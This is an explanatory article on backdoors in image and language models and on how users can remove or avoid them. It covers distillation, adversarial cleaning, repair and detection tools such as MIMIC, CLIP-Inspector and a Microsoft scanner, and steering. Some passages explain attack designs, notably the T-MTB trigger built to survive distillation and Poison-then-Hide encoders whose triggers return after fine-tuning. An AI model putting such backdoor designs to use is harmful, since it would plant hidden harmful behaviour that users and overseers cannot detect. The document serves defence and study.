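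They treat the original task, the backdoor and the cleaning as three tasks that the model learns in sequence. Cleaning is complete if the backdoor's effects are gone and the model does about as well on clean data as one that was never poisoned. They derive that this is possible only if the cleaning task is aligned with the backdoor task and orthogonal to the original task. In the toy classifier, the company would need photographs with something like the patch in the corner, labeled with the person's correct name. Then *t* is above zero, and training can reduce *w*.

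The company doesn't have the patch, so it has to search for a substitute. Zhu and colleagues' method builds on adversarial training, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell_{adv}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean pictures. For the second, the user searches for a small change δ that misleads the model as much as possible, then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. The change should act on the same features as the trigger but leave the content of the picture intact. If it misleads the model for some other reason, training on it may reduce accuracy without removing the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues report that their method removes backdoors almost completely and that attack success rates stay low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoors.

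### Training a separate student on the teacher's answers

With distillation, the user doesn't copy the teacher's weights at all. A separate student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. For language models, this often means matching the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, training reduces the difference

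$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_{v}p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. If the trigger never appears in the user's prompts, the teacher never shows the hidden behaviour, and the student has little chance to learn it.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) tested whether distilling a poisoned teacher into a clean model removes the trigger. It used six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests, and distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of requests in the teachers, but on less than 6% in the students. Five of the six were weak even in the teacher, at 37% or less, so the best evidence for the defence is the sixth, whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

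The researchers then designed a backdoor, T-MTB, that survives distillation much better. The attacker guesses what data the user will use for distillation and builds a trigger from several words that are common in it but rarely occur together. The teacher misbehaves openly only when all the words are present. A single word makes the hidden behaviour slightly more likely. This hardly ever shows in the teacher's text, but it affects the probabilities the student copies.

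Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are normally −7, a probability of 0.09%, and each of three trigger words adds 3. With one word, the probability is 1.8%, so the teacher nearly always refuses. A student can learn the effect of each word from separate prompts. If the effects add up, all three words together give log-odds of 2, a probability of 88%, even though the student never saw them together.

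The experiments fit this explanation. De Muri and colleagues removed every prompt that contained a trigger word, then gradually put those prompts back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as the share of such prompts rose, and most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one trigger word.

The next table shows how often a student based on Llama 3 answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. The rate without the trigger is in brackets.

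| Data the attacker prepared for | User distils on general instructions | On real conversations | On programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.9% (1.9%) | 7.8% (2.2%) | 8.9% (2.3%) |
| Instructions and conversations | 13.8% (2.2%) | 37.7% (4.2%) | 11.8% (3.2%) |
| All three | 16.9% (2.6%) | 59.9% (6.4%) | 36.9% (9.0%) |

The trigger worked on the teachers about 99% of the time, so distillation still removed much of the backdoor. The two lowest success rates among the students, 7.8% and 8.9%, would give an attacker nothing that an ordinary student doesn't, because students of a clean teacher answered 9% to 10% of the same requests without a trigger. The trigger did have an effect in the two students with the lowest rates, but only because poisoning had also trained the teacher to refuse more firmly when the trigger was absent.

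A second backdoor, which made the model answer in French, gives a clearer result because clean students almost never answered in French. When the attacker had prepared for general instructions, the trigger worked 62.8% of the time in a student distilled on general instructions, 50.2% in one distilled on programming tasks, 13.4% in one distilled on conversations and 10.6% in one distilled on mathematics. When the attacker prepared for more kinds of data, the success rate for mathematics fell to 2.5% or less.

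The user's choice of data matters more than the fact that no weights are copied. Private or specialised prompts offer more protection than a popular public collection, but the user can't simply remove the suspicious words, since they are ordinary English. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either. When De Muri and colleagues raised it tenfold for a student trained with LoRA, the success rate for harmful requests rose from 22.9% to 48.2%. A high rate can move a fine-tuned model away from the attacker's weights, but distillation trains the student to imitate the attacker's model, so every step brings it closer.

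Filtering the teacher's answers may not be enough. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, forum post, November 2026) describes earlier work in which traits such as political censorship passed from teacher to student even after researchers removed the examples that obviously showed them. Those traits needed no trigger, so the case is different, but the result suggests that harmless-looking answers can still pass on unwanted behaviour.

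### Seven defences against one attack

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, mostly on a ResNet-50 encoder and aerial pictures in 45 classes. Their results also show why the user must test the student as well as the teacher. In the released encoder, the trigger produced the target class on 0.01% of pictures, so even a user who tried the exact trigger on the teacher would have found nothing. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger worked on 87% of pictures.

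Two of the defences, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, try to detect a backdoor by working out what its trigger might be. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures from every other class to one class. DECREE is for encoders without labels, and looks for a small pattern that makes all representations alike. Neither flagged any of the five released encoders. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five students, but the real target was not among its five most suspicious classes. DECREE again flagged none.

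Three others (fine-pruning, MIMIC and MARTINI) try to repair the model. MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder. The researchers used either a clean or a pruned encoder as the reference. MARTINI reconstructs possible triggers and trains the model to answer correctly when they are present. After each repair, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean data and measured the attack success rate again.

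| Repair | When the user applies it | ASR right after repair | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-pruning | After fine-tuning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | After fine-tuning | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Before fine-tuning | 3.8% | 47.5% |
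| MIMIC, pruned reference | After fine-tuning | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | After fine-tuning | 99.9% | 81.5% |

Most of the repairs appear to work until the user trains the model again. Fine-pruning weakened the backdoor in a student model but cut its accuracy from 93% to 62%, and the training that restored the accuracy also restored much of the backdoor. MARTINI reduced accuracy by about as much and did not weaken the trigger.

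MIMIC with a clean encoder as its reference came close to removing the trigger from the fine-tuned student, which still classified 6.7% of triggered pictures as the target class. A model without a backdoor would score about 2%, because some of the pictures really belong to that class. With a margin of error of 5.5 points, the result is consistent with complete removal. But a user who already has a clean encoder might as well start from it.

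The sixth defence, DeDe, rejects suspicious inputs without changing the model. It let through few triggered pictures, but the trigger still worked on 96% of those. It also rejected 79% of clean pictures, or 89% with CLIP.

CLIP-Inspector was the exception. It reconstructs a trigger using pictures from outside the model's task, and can then use that trigger to repair the model. After Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting, it flagged all five poisoned CLIP models. Repair cut the attack success rate to 2.15%, about what a clean model would score, and left accuracy at 95%. But it works only for CLIP, and the published results don't include another round of clean fine-tuning after the repair, the step at which fine-pruning and MIMIC failed.

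A user should therefore repeat any check after each round of training, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no trigger. Neural Cleanse and DECREE would have labeled nearly all of these students clean, however often the user ran them.

### Scanning and steering language models

Language models have too many possible outputs to check class by class, so they need other tools. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no training or knowledge of the backdoor. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts memorised text and looks for fragments that change the model's internal attention in a characteristic way and make its output much less random. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because an approximate version often activates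 the backdoor too.

The scanner requires the model's files, and it finds a backdoor more easily when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed command, than when the output varies. Fine-tuning may change what the model has memorized and how it responds, so scanning the teacher does not replace scanning the student.

A user who suspects a backdoor could also try to suppress it while the model runs by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's representations to push its behaviour in some direction. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights in *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post of 24 November 2026. They derived one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models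 without breaking them. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

Another forum post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, finds that the usual measure can overstate how well this kind of defence works. When the measure accounted for differently worded refusals, the success of one defence fell from 75% to 28% on a Qwen model and from 95% to 46% on a Llama model. Neither post is peer-reviewed, but both give reasons to doubt that steering is a ready-made fix.

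*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian trade report (Antipov, 2026), describes a method for a user who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean version of the model. The user makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different backdoor in each. Components that change in all the copies, but not in control versions, probably help to turn triggers into hidden behaviour. The user suppresses these components in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it briefly to restore its quality. The researchers reportedly removed several kinds of backdoor this way, including one that inserted dangerous code. The method assumes that an unknown backdoor uses the same components as the planted ones. Its last step is also clean fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues' image backdoors returned after clean fine-tuning.

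### Starting from a trusted model

Instead of relying on these repairs, the user can start from a teacher they have good reason to trust. Some of the repairs need a trusted model anyway. MIMIC worked best with a clean reference, and De Muri and colleagues began distillation with students that were already trained and clean. Using the suspect teacher makes sense mainly when it is much better at the job than any trusted one.

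The user has to trust both the publisher and the file. Comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the publisher lists would expose a tampered copy from a mirror site, or one with a few edited neurons, as in Microsoft's Lazarus attack. The fingerprint can't show that the publisher is honest or that the publisher's own teacher was clean. TechRadar's report on Lazarus, *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, passes on the advice to verify a model's integrity, audit its weights and restrict what an agent may do. Restrictions help even if a trigger survives, because an agent that can't read credentials or contact unknown servers can't leak the credentials.

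A company with only a few photographs of each employee has the most to gain from a trusted teacher. It can't retrain every layer without overfitting, and it might not have enough data to restore the model after SEAM trains it on random labels. If it has to use an unknown teacher, it can prune silent neurons, which takes little data. It can also retrain a layer or two more than the publisher recommends and measure how much accuracy it loses.

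A company that can retrain the whole model can prune the teacher and then fine-tune all the layers with a learning rate that rises and falls, or distil the teacher into a trusted student using prompts that an attacker couldn't easily predict. If it can afford to, it could train a standard architecture from random weights, which keeps nothing from the attacker as long as the training data is clean. Otherwise it has to weigh how much better the suspect teacher is against the cost of cleaning it.

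A repair that lasts only until the next round of training is of little use to a company that adapts its model repeatedly. New clean data may weaken the trigger further, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' coding agent, or bring it back, as in Jin and colleagues' repaired encoders. The company would have to scan the model after every round, with tools that can miss the backdoor each time, whereas it chooses a trusted teacher only once. Whichever teacher it uses, it should keep a copy of the model from before each round, so that if a scan finds a problem, it can work out when the problem appeared and go back to an earlier version.
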